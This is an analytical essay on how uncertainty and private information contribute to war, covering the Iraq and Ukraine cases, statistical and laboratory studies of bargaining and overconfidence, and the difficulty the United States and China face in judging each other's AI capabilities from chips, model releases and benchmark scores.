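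In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an online debate with the political scientist David Lake, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the invasion can be explained without assuming anyone was irrational. American leaders thought a nuclear bomb would protect Saddam from any outside attempt to remove him. From the 1991 Gulf War, they also expected fairly small losses if they defeated him before he had one. In terms of Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming, the effect of arming looked large and the cost of a preventive war looked small.

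Those conditions had existed for years, so Debs and Monteiro attribute the war's timing to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. They also made an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous, because the administration worried, on flimsy evidence, that Iraq might give one to terrorists. Debs and Monteiro see the war as applying the "one percent doctrine," a view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that an unlikely but disastrous threat should be treated as certain.

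By comparison, North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not invade it. Debs and Monteiro argue that a war there would have brought much heavier losses, since North Korea could have hit the United States and its allies hard with conventional weapons. They also argue that a bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few military options against North Korea. On this account, the expected losses from war mattered more than the strength of the evidence that a programme existed.

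Saddam let United Nations weapons inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002, after an absence of nearly four years, but Debs and Monteiro describe the inspectors' findings as ambiguous. In December, Iraq submitted a declaration of nearly 12,000 pages denying that it had banned weapons. The denial convinced few people in Washington, because an Iraq that was hiding weapons would have issued one too. Lake argues that Saddam could have done much more to clear up the uncertainty, but instead deliberately obscured his actions and intentions throughout the 1990s and after the inspectors returned.

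After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep Iran, Israel and people inside Iraq unsure whether he had them. Lake emphasises Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority. If Saddam had proved to the Americans that he was weak, his other enemies would have found out as well. Unlike Japan in 1904, which could not safely reveal its strength to the state it was bargaining with, Iraq may have been unable to safely reveal its weakness to its other enemies.

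Saddam also misjudged the United States. He hoped that Russia or France would oppose an invasion and that, if this failed, American casualties would turn the public against the war. Debs and Monteiro call this strategy risky but not irrational. Lake finds it harder to understand, because Saddam still did not give way even though the United States had clearly intended to attack since the autumn of 2002.

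Lake does not think private information was an important obstacle to a deal. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that the information failures in Washington and Baghdad were "of their own making" and calls for a new theory of war based on how people actually behave. In the later debate, he adds that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing WMD. He sees this as a false belief rather than uncertainty, and argues that a model of uncertainty cannot explain where it came from. Debs and Monteiro reply that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and doubted they would catch a future attempt in time.

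Public statements cannot settle this disagreement, because officials who wanted support for a war had reason to sound certain. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 gives Lake some support, since most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Debs and Monteiro's basic model leaves out false alarms, but the agencies reported evidence of an Iraqi programme that did not exist. They can explain why doubt would have been dangerous, but a good part of the American error came from misreading the evidence.

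They are more persuasive on Saddam's audiences. He had been trying to impress Iran and his opponents at home for more than a decade, so this alone cannot explain why war came in 2003. Lake had made a similar complaint about bargaining theory, arguing that information and commitment problems are always present and so cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. Debs and Monteiro answer that the severity of these problems varies with the quality of intelligence, the size of the expected power shift and the cost of war.

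Debs and Monteiro have more difficulty explaining the cost of the war. Lake argues that the administration defined success as removing Saddam and failed to consider what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. He suspects that this was deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have reduced public support. Debs and Monteiro also oppose a preventive strike on Iran's nuclear facilities as too costly, and an article in the Washington Monthly questions how it could be if invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade was not. Their model depends only on the cost that leaders expected, so it can still show why they chose war. But it takes a badly mistaken expectation as given, and Lake is right that this mistake needs its own explanation.

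Lake still uses the bargaining approach, and *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes war as a failure of bargaining. The two sides in the 2013 debate agreed on many points, including the effect of the 2001 attacks and the difference between Iraq and North Korea.

Proof that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction (WMD) would have removed the main public argument for invading in 2003. It might not have ended the conflict, because Saddam could have restarted a programme later and could not credibly promise not to. Debs and Monteiro also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether WMD were the administration's real motive or a useful political argument. Scholars still disagree about whether Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, would have invaded as president. If Gore would not have, George W. Bush's own beliefs mattered as much as the lack of information about Iraq.

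### Ukraine before February 2022

Ukraine did little to arm or mobilise before Russia invaded in February 2022, though scholars often expect a state that is unsure of a rival's intentions to do so or even strike first. In April 2021 Russia held its largest exercises near the border since 2014. It held another major exercise that September, and left some forces in place after each. Ukraine responded in November with an exercise of only 8,500 troops. It did not mobilise, and its leaders publicly played down American warnings of an attack.

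This was partly because many Ukrainian officials did not believe the warnings. Ukrainian intelligence expected Russia to make certain preparations before invading, and Russia never made them. At least one senior intelligence official refused to believe that Russia would attack until hours before it did. The government had approved a new territorial defence force in July 2021, but its units were only beginning to fill up in the last weeks before the war. American officials had warned that Russia would probably try to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, but only about 200 national guard soldiers were defending it when Russian forces arrived.

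But uncertainty about what kind of attack was coming also gave Ukraine reasons to be cautious. For years, Russia had relied heavily on disinformation, covert operations and limited fighting, including in Donbas in eastern Ukraine. In late 2021, Ukrainian leaders were most afraid of an assassination or a coup. Mobilising against an invasion could have caused economic and political disruption that would help a coup succeed, and Russia could have made the disruption worse by delaying its attack and forcing Ukraine to stay mobilised. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that warning the public openly would have cost $7 billion a month. Ukrainian leaders also remembered that in 2008 Russia had baited Georgia into shelling the breakaway region of South Ossetia and used the shelling as a reason to invade.

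Before the invasion, Ukraine did not know how much help it would get. The United States and Britain were sending increasing amounts of aid, but Ukraine had no security guarantees, and NATO's members disagreed about how much support to give. A weak state that might have to fight alone has good reason not to provoke a stronger one. Uncertainty about outside support could therefore make Ukraine more careful, even though uncertainty about Russia's intentions gave it a reason to prepare for war.

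This argument is a useful correction to the idea that uncertainty always makes states more aggressive, but the Ukrainian evidence for it is not conclusive. Zelensky explained his choices after the invasion, when he had reason to present them as prudent. Ukraine was also much weaker than Russia, so it might have avoided a pre-emptive strike even if it had known exactly what Russia planned. Better information might instead have led it to mobilise and move its troops into position earlier. On the morning of the invasion, the brigade responsible for defending Kyiv was still leaving its base.

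The models of hidden strength apply more directly to Russia, because Russia chose to attack. Its leaders apparently expected a quick victory, but Ukrainian forces held Kyiv, and the Russian army withdrew from the area within weeks. Many outsiders made the same mistake. The most senior American military officer had warned that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

Ukraine's strength in 2022 was harder to reveal than Japan's in 1904, because Ukraine itself may not have known how well it would fight. Its partners were reluctant to promise large amounts of aid until it showed that it could resist, so the strength that mattered most depended partly on how the first weeks of the war went. No inspection could have given Russia a reliable estimate beforehand. If Russian leaders had foreseen a long war in which the West gave Ukraine large-scale support, they would have had much less reason to invade when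 and how they did. But they also wanted political control over Ukraine, and a more accurate forecast of the war would not have given the two governments a way to settle that dispute.

### Cases chosen because war came

Scholars study these four cases because a war broke out, which makes them poor evidence of how often misreading causes war. Suppose a government seriously misread its rival in 80 of 100 crises. Ten of the 100 crises ended in war, including eight with a misreading. A historian who studied only the wars would find a misreading in 80 percent of them and might conclude that it was a major cause. But governments also misread their rivals in 72 of the 90 crises that ended peacefully, which is also 80 percent, so in this example misreading made no difference to the chance of war.

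The missile gap did not lead to war, and many other peaceful crises have probably attracted less attention because nothing dramatic followed. Fearon accepts that private information is always present in international politics, so it cannot by itself explain why bargaining fails in some disputes and not in others. Scholars need to compare disputes that differed in the quality of information or in the losses war would have caused. Debs and Monteiro do this with Iraq and North Korea, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Lake also points out that they based their theory on the Iraq War. The war can therefore illustrate the theory but not test it independently.

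Scholars have also drawn many of their ideas about uncertainty from the First World War. In 1914, every government expected a war between regular armies, and tight alliances made it fairly clear who would support whom, except in Britain's case. A theory based on that crisis can easily leave out the kinds of uncertainty that Ukraine faced.

Hindsight also affects which estimates look like misreadings. If Russia had defeated Japan quickly, historians would have had little reason to ask why the tsar was so confident. If Kyiv had fallen in three days, the American warning would have looked like good analysis. The evidence available before each war would have been the same.

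Leaders' own explanations are not reliable evidence either. A government that wants a war for territory, prestige or political advantage may describe it as a response to a growing threat because that sounds more defensible, and it may even believe this. Documents full of worry about a rival's growth can therefore make preventive motives look more important than they were.

Case histories can still show what a comparison of outcomes would miss. The Japanese case shows why a state that wanted a settlement could not use its best evidence to get one. The Iraqi case suggests a reason for hiding weakness that a model with only two states leaves out. But historians cannot observe what a better-informed tsar would have done in 1904. Quek argues in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) that this kind of explanation is difficult to test with observational data, and instead uses laboratory experiments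 that vary what the players know and whether power will shift.

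## Statistical studies and bargaining experiments

A statistical study can include the peaceful crises that histories of particular wars leave out. Researchers can compare thousands of pairs of states, most of which never fought, over many decades and test whether those with more uncertainty between them fought more often. But no archive contains a number for each government's uncertainty. Researchers can look up the size of the Japanese army in 1904, for example, but not how uncertain Russian leaders were about it. They therefore measure something they expect to rise and fall with uncertainty, such as how evenly matched two states were.

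Many of these studies also count disputes rather than wars, because wars are rare. The usual source, the Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting, so a crisis like the one over Berlin in 1961 counts as a dispute even though no war followed. A finding that uncertainty leads to more disputes therefore applies to the kind of crisis that the missile gap made more dangerous, but it may not hold for war.

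### Why private information makes war hard to predict

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that better data would not fully solve the problem. If private information causes wars, nobody should be able to reliably predict which crises will become wars, even with all the information the two governments share. The error term is the part of a statistical model that covers whatever the researcher's variables cannot explain.

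If both sides can see that A has the stronger army, this changes the terms of a settlement but, as in Fearon's model, gives neither side a reason to fight. The same is true of any fact that both can see, such as an alliance or a new railway. A may demand too much because of something it does not know about B, but if a visible sign reliably showed that B would refuse, A would ask for less.

Gartzke compares this to poker. If each player always held the same hand, everyone would soon learn who had the best cards, and nobody would bet against that player. The game works only because someone shuffles the deck. He also compares it to a stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know and change only in response to surprises.

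According to the argument, a rational government can misjudge a particular rival but will not make the same mistake consistently. Some governments demand too much and end up at war, while others offer more than they needed to and stay at peace, and nothing they could have seen beforehand distinguishes the two groups.

Gartzke concludes that statistical models of war are better at predicting peace than at predicting war. A model can correctly forecast that two small, distant countries with no quarrel will not fight. Most pairs of states are like this, so the model may look accurate even if it does little better than chance on the crises that could become wars.

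The problem is worse for case studies. If Gartzke is right, some crises must have ended in a settlement even though every cause of war was present. The outcome of a single crisis therefore cannot confirm or refute the theory. By this standard, the missile gap is not strong evidence against the view that hidden strength causes war, nor is the Russo-Japanese War strong evidence for it. Researchers need a large sample, including crises that ended peacefully.

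Gartzke identifies one way to test this theory, which would not be worth much if it could survive every counterexample. Some pairs of states should be better than others at learning about each other without fighting, perhaps because their governments can send signals that rivals believe. Those pairs should fight less often. Researchers can also use secret records that become available after a war, although Gartzke warns that someone who already knows a state fought may too easily conclude that it had always been determined to fight.

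His argument also depends on governments being right on average. He cites an earlier remark by Fearon that academics could predict wars better than leaders only if leaders had significant cognitive biases. If governments regularly overestimate their chances, an outsider who knows this can predict wars that surprise the governments. Private information among rational states therefore makes wars unpredictable, while wars caused by shared biases should be easier to forecast.

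### How often such crises should end in war

Gartzke illustrated the argument with Fearon's $100 game. A has an even chance of winning a fight and would lose $20 by fighting. Only B knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be any value from zero to some upper limit. Gartzke calculated that A would make the largest demand that a B with an average cost would accept. About half of Bs would refuse, so about half of the crises under these conditions should become wars.

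That prediction was mistaken, though it seemed to give researchers something to test. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) pointed out in *Testing War in the Error Term* that A also loses money if war breaks out, so it should demand less. Suppose B's cost could be as high as $50. An average B would lose $25 by fighting, which makes war worth $25 to it, so it would let A take up to $75. If A demands $75, half of all Bs fight, and A gets $52.50 on average. If A demands $65, only the 30 percent of Bs with costs below $15 fight, and A gets $54.50 on average.

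In general, the chance of war is one half minus A's cost divided by twice the highest possible cost for B. If A's cost is higher than the highest possible cost for B, A does not risk war at all. The table shows the chance of war for several values:

| A's cost of fighting | B's cost is between $0 and $25 | B's cost is between $0 and $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $10 | 30% | 40% |
| $20 | 10% | 30% |
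| $30 | 0% | 20% |

The theory therefore does not predict a single rate of war. To predict the rate, a researcher would have to measure A's cost and the range of costs A thought B might have.

Comparing different kinds of states does not avoid this difficulty. Suppose war costs democracies $20 and other states $10. If both face rivals whose costs could be as high as $50, democracies fight in 30 percent of crises and other states in 40 percent. But if the other states face rivals whose costs cannot exceed $25, they also fight in 30 percent. A researcher would then see no difference in how often the two groups fight, even though war costs democracies twice as much.

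These percentages also assume that A makes a single final offer. Fey and Ramsay found that, under any bargaining rules, if the two sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, a state with higher costs never faces a higher expected chance of war than it would with lower costs. Researchers therefore know which direction to expect, but to test this they still have to observe costs that the states were hiding.

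### Battles that either admiral could avoid

David Lindsey tested mutual optimism without measuring beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) quotes his summary of the study, which covers every British naval battle between squadrons from 1650 to 1833. Either admiral could have avoided fighting in some of these battles by sailing away, while only one could in the others.

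Lindsey found that the visible strength of two fleets was substantially less useful for predicting the winner of a battle when either side could have left. An admiral who could see that the enemy had many more ships would normally leave if he could. If he stayed, he probably knew something that made up for the difference, such as how well his crews were trained, so visible strength should do little to predict the winner. If only one side could leave, the other might have to fight even when it was obviously weaker, so visible strength should predict the winner better.

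This is some of the best evidence that commanders acted on private information, because the test uses only facts that historians can look up. But the same result could occur even if neither admiral had private information. If clearly weaker fleets sailed away, the remaining battles would mostly be between similar fleets, and small differences in the number of ships might not predict the winner well. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare battles with similar differences in visible strength.

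Battles that either side could avoid also resemble Fey and Ramsay's dice game, in which a fight required both sides' consent. Fully rational players should refuse a wasteful fight under those rules, but the admirals fought. Perhaps they did not consider what the enemy's willingness to fight revealed, or perhaps a battle could bring an admiral rewards that made it worthwhile. Most of the wars had already begun when the admirals made these decisions, so the study provides little evidence about why governments start wars.

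The standard measure of visible strength is also a poor guide to who wins disputes between states. It compares two states on an index of population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) that it predicted outcomes barely better than guessing. Lindsey's reasoning suggests this might happen because states avoid disputes they are obviously going to lose. But Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better, so much of the problem was the index. Many studies of uncertainty use this index to decide which states were evenly matched.

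### Evenly matched states

Reed thought uncertainty was greatest between states of similar strength, so he used equality of strength as a proxy for uncertainty. He found that militarised conflict was more likely between such states.

Reed's result fits an explanation based on private information, but it cannot show that private information caused the pattern, because power transition theory predicts the same pattern without assuming any uncertainty.

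Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, argues that studies of equally powerful states wrongly treat all such pairs as alike, and that the important factor is how uncertain the two sides are about the costs of fighting. Two states may have the same total score on a power index because one has more soldiers and the other has more steel. They may find it much harder to foresee the costs of a war than two states with similar armies and industries.

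Muhammet Bas, who also developed the models of secret progress with Coe, and Robert Schub found that states were on average more careful when the outcome of a conflict was more uncertain, so greater uncertainty went with less conflict. This seems to contradict Reed's conclusion. They measured this uncertainty from the strength of all the states that might take part. As Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes, they looked at both whether a dispute began and how many began each year. They took account of distance, shared borders, alliances, rivalries and types of government.

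Both results could be right, because uncertainty does not always come from private information. Two governments may be equally unsure how a war would end, for example because neither knows whether a third country would join. In that case neither has a reason to bluff, and if their leaders dislike risk, the bargaining range is wider.

When armies are evenly matched, neither side can easily tell who would win, and what each side keeps secret could also make a large difference to the result. A study that uses equality of strength as a proxy for private information may therefore mix the effect of private information, which is a cause of war, with the effect of shared uncertainty, which is a reason for caution.

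### Allies that a rival cannot count on

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub, 2016) found that conflict was more likely when states had secret alliances. Secret alliances are a more direct measure of private information than equality is, because a state with a secret ally knows that it may have help in a war, but its rival does not. However, a government that expects conflict, or plans to start one, has more reason to sign a secret alliance, so part of the correlation may exist because the danger of war leads governments to form these alliances.

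*Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* studies cases in which an ally's leader comes to depend on a different group of domestic supporters. Other countries may then no longer know whether that leader would honour the alliance. In data on disputes from 1920 to 2001, conflict between two rivals became more likely after such a change in a country allied with only one of them, but not in a country allied with both. The effect was strongest and most consistent when the ally was not a democracy.

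If political change abroad simply made the world more unstable, it should have had an effect whether or not the two rivals shared the ally, so the comparison with shared allies helps rule out that explanation. The change also began outside the two rivals, so their own preparations for a fight are less likely to have caused it. But a new domestic coalition may make an ally less reliable, not just harder to read. The rival would then have a better chance of winning, and the study would have measured a shift in power as well as uncertainty.

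Ukraine was also unsure of outside support before 2022, which may have made it more cautious, but one country cannot disprove an average over eight decades. The statistical result also does not identify which rival became bolder. Uncertainty about an ally could embolden the state facing the alliance while restraining the state that depends on it.

### Measuring uncertainty from written estimates

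Estimates of foreign armies published by governments and research institutes offer a more direct way to measure uncertainty. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) used public estimates of military strength to study why some countries are harder to assess than others. They argue that uncertainty depends on both the country being assessed and its strategic environment. They studied the sources of uncertainty rather than whether it leads to war, but a good measure of uncertainty would help answer that question too.

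Any measure based on estimates can miss errors that the estimators share. In August 1960, American agencies' forecasts of Soviet missile launchers differed widely, so a researcher could see the uncertainty. But even the lowest forecast was far too high.

Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, used software to analyse the tone and topics of 188 National Intelligence Estimates. The American analysts who wrote them seemed at least as uncertain about rivals similar in strength to the United States as about much weaker ones, and found the similar ones more threatening. This does not fit bargaining theories that, contrary to Reed's view, imply more uncertainty between unequal rivals than between equal ones.

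This measure is closer to what governments thought than an index of steel production and troop numbers is. But the language of an estimate can be a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. The 1957 estimate of Soviet missiles gave many exact figures that rested on an arbitrary number. Analysts may also write differently about a dangerous rival because they expect senior officials to read the estimate more closely.

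Spying also complicates all of these studies, because governments spy hardest on the countries they fear most, as the United States did with the U-2 and the Corona satellites. If governments generally learn most about their most dangerous rivals, uncertainty could be lowest where the risk of war is highest. In a simple comparison, uncertainty might then appear to prevent conflict, even if it makes each rivalry more dangerous.

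Maryum Alam is trying to estimate uncertainty statistically instead of choosing a proxy for it. In the project described in *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Alam models the start of a conflict as the result of two processes that a researcher can only partly observe, one of which produces information problems. When no conflict starts, the researcher cannot tell whether two states understood each other well or misunderstood each other but had nothing to fight about. To separate these cases, the researcher has to assume which facts affect which process, and the estimate of uncertainty is only as good as those assumptions.

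### Expected growth

Studies of preventive war need to measure how strong a government expected its rival to become. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to predict each state's future power, and from that its future chance of winning a war. The higher a state's expected chance of winning in the future, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

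This result, which concerns war rather than disputes of all kinds, is evidence for the preventive motive and against Gartzke's view of commitment problems. Gartzke had argued that preventive wars should be rare, because each side would have to fight until the other could no longer recover, and both would foresee how destructive this would be. He thought that if no future growth were hidden, the two sides could agree in advance on the terms that would eventually end the war. The statistical result suggests that expected growth makes war more likely anyway. But preventive wars could still be rare, because a very small risk remains small even if it doubles.

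The result provides little evidence about whether misread growth causes wars, because a researcher's forecast shows what a government might reasonably have expected from the data, and the government may have expected something else. For example, a model based on past figures for population, industry and military spending would not have produced the American forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. It would also miss a secret weapons programme of the kind Debs and Monteiro describe.

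### Leaders who are too sure

Schub's *Are You Certain?* measures how certain leaders and officials were in private discussions of 44 Cold War crises involving the United States, and compares this with whether war followed. The study uses more than 850 texts from declassified documents, each recording what one speaker said.

Schub studies overprecision, which means being surer of an estimate than the evidence justifies. Certainty differs from optimism, since a leader may be very sure that a war would go badly. Leaders were overprecise most often when they had no combat experience or left the officials in charge of diplomacy out of the discussion. In those conditions, greater certainty could make war more likely.

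The $100 game shows why. If A knows that B's cost could be anywhere between $0 and $50, its best demand is $65, and the chance of war is 30 percent. If A instead feels certain that B's cost is $25, the average of that range, it will demand $75 because it thinks B will accept, and the chance of war rises to 50 percent. A's only mistake is ignoring how wrong its estimate might be. It has not overestimated its own strength or, on average, underestimated B's costs.

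Schub's evidence is closer to actual decisions than any index of national strength, and it covers crises that did not become wars. But all the crises involved one country, and few ended in war. People at a meeting may also sound more certain than they are because they want to win the argument.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In an experiment such as Quek's, the researcher decides what each player knows, and can change only that and compare the results.

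Dustin Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested what happens when players divide money repeatedly and their bargaining strength changes. His model predicts that when strength is shifting, players cooperate less well if they expect to meet again, although that expectation often helps people cooperate by giving each a reason to protect the relationship. As predicted, his players, who could earn money from the game, wasted more through conflict when another round was more likely.

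The earlier example of a declining state shows why. With two years to divide, the state expected 130 from fighting immediately and at most 100 from peace. If there were a third year and its strength stayed low, fighting immediately would be worth 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200. Peace would be worth at most 110, which is all 100 from the first year plus the 10 it could expect from fighting in the second. The gap grows from 30 to 90 because the state would be weak for two years instead of one.

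Tingley's result supports the logic of commitment problems because people responded to a longer future as the model predicted. It does not show how people respond when they must guess how fast a rival is growing.

Dominic Johnson and colleagues studied confidence in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Their subjects played the leaders of imaginary countries disputing newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, they predicted how well they would do compared with the other players. They were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was related to expectations of success across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not tell whether the hormone or some other difference between the sexes explained the relationship.

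The researchers did not assign confidence to the players, so this part of the experiment has the same weakness as a historical comparison. Aggressive people may be more confident and also more willing to attack, without the confidence causing the attack. Players in any such game also risk little, so they may attack out of curiosity or boredom. Unlike the players, a government has advisers who can object to a bad plan, although Schub's results suggest that leaders do not always listen to the right ones.

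Scholars have disagreed about whether people who work in national security judge uncertainty better than ordinary players do. Some expected officials to have fewer biases than the public, while others thought they might be especially overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (Friedman 2025) tested nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgments. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and shared biases common among the general public.

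Friedman's results are a problem for Gartzke's assumption that governments' beliefs are right on average. If officials are regularly surer than they should be, some wars may come from a predictable mistake, and information about the rival would not be enough to prevent them. But Friedman tested individuals, and a government whose officials disagree openly could still judge better than they do separately.

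Friedman also found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too often judged false statements to be true. This could make them see weapons programmes that do not exist, as American agencies did in Iraq. Depending on the question, it could also make them wrongly accept that a rival has stopped building a bomb. Intelligence agencies that mostly ask whether a threat exists would be more likely to see a false threat than to miss a real one.

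*The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments. Overconfidence may therefore be easier to reduce than secrecy, since a government can train its own analysts without a rival's permission. But officials on a course have no reason to defend a particular answer, whereas the Air Force did when it estimated Soviet missiles.

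## How much of a rival's AI capability can be seen from outside

The United States and China both expect artificial intelligence to add to their economic and military strength, but neither can be sure how good the other's AI is or how good it will be in two years. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), few enough to fit on one or two hard drives.

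A satellite can photograph a missile site, but it can't photograph the numbers that make up an AI model. Foreign governments therefore have to judge a rival's AI from things they can see, such as buildings, chip sales, products and test scores. American analysts had a similar problem when they forecast 500 Soviet bombers from the floor space of a Moscow factory, and their reasoning could go wrong at every step.

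### Factories, missiles and models

Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images and public records reveal a rival's weapons and roughly how much data centre capacity it has. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out what programs those data centres are running and what the resulting AI can do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way, whereas nuclear technology needs distinctive plants with few other uses. Even an outsider who had a copy of a model might not know whether an army was using it.

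| | Industrial strength | Nuclear strength | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can count | Population, steel, energy use, soldiers | Test explosions, missile launches, plants, launchers | Data centres, chip sales, released models and their test scores |
| What stays hidden | How well the army would fight | Early research, war plans, how many weapons leaders intend to build | Unreleased models, training methods, what the chips are doing, military uses |
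| How long a build-up takes | Decades | Years: the Soviet Union had 4 ICBM launchers in 1961 and 91 in 1963 | A year or more for most large data centres, but only weeks or months between new models |

The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, long enough for satellites to correct it. AI capabilities can change a great deal in much less time. In March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. An intelligence estimate written in March could have been accurate then and badly out of date by the end of the year.

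### From chips to models

Compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of AI to see. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity, and private research groups publish data on them and on chip sales. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Models have improved steadily as developers trained them with more compute, so a country with very few chips is unlikely to have a leading model.

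But two developers can get very different results from the same number of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing to train Grok 3 as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1. The two models came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same on Epoch's index of general ability, which combines many tests. Grok 3 scored 138.7 and R1 scored 139.3. An analyst who judged them by counting chips would have expected Grok 3 to be far better.

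R1 caused alarm in the United States, where the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment." The alarm was largely because R1 seemed so cheap. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 had used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025, investors who had expected AI to need ever more hardware sold their shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value.

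Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, which it could not talk about because of American export controls. DeepSeek's own figure could also be true, since it covers one training run and Wang's covers everything the company owned. But a company with banned chips has good reason to hide them, and an American executive may prefer to attribute a Chinese success to smuggled hardware rather than better engineering. Outsiders could not tell how many chips DeepSeek had by examining its R1 model.

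A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing work for the army. Since late 2024, developers have built models that do better when they spend more computing time reasoning about a problem, so the number of chips still matters after training. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model and give each one more time on a problem. The number of chips is therefore a better guide to how much AI a country can use than to how good its best model is.

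### From released to unreleased models

Foreign analysts can usually test only what a company lets them use. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that at first only trusted testers would have access to the most powerful of those abilities. A foreign government that tested the public version would have underestimated the model's cybersecurity ability.

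At the time, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They wanted investors to believe that their businesses were growing fast and governments to believe that their models were safe. An AI company's announcements reach investors, regulators and foreign intelligence agencies at the same time, so an agency cannot easily tell which audience the company had in mind. Saddam Hussein also had more than one audience, and he could not reassure the Americans without also reassuring Iran.

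The error from unreleased models could be as large as the gap analysts are trying to measure. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If the developer of the leading closed model has a secret model that is another four months ahead, the real gap is twice the visible one. The developers of open-weight models may also have unreleased models, in which case the gap could be smaller than it looks.

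Major developers are also disclosing less about the models they do release, including their size and training data. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

Even developers do not know everything their models can do. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail at a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing time, so a developer that has not run the longer attempt may not know it would work. Neither side has the answer in that case, so it is not private information, and a government that opened its laboratories to foreign inspectors could still be unable to tell them how strong its AI was.

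### From test scores to real work

The results of benchmarks, which are tests of AI models, can depend heavily on how the tester runs them, even though they seem to provide the kind of hard numbers that American estimators lacked in the 1950s. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. An analyst could conclude either that OpenAI's model was behind its main competitor or that it had mastered the test.

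Testing models in a standard setup is fairer for comparing them, but a foreign government would probably care more about how a model performs in a setup adapted to it, because an army that relied on the model would also adapt its software to get the most out of it. Outsiders who know the model less well than its developer may never find the best setup, so they will tend to underestimate what it can do.

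A high test score can also exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often consist of easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, but on this work Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable.

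Other tests of professional work can produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but found it weak at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar weakness in an earlier version, which was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model on Epoch's overall index but three points behind on software. The overall score would be a poor guide for a government that mainly wanted to know how well a rival's AI could write military software.

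Developers can also choose which results to publish. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model and concluded that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 96 percent, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

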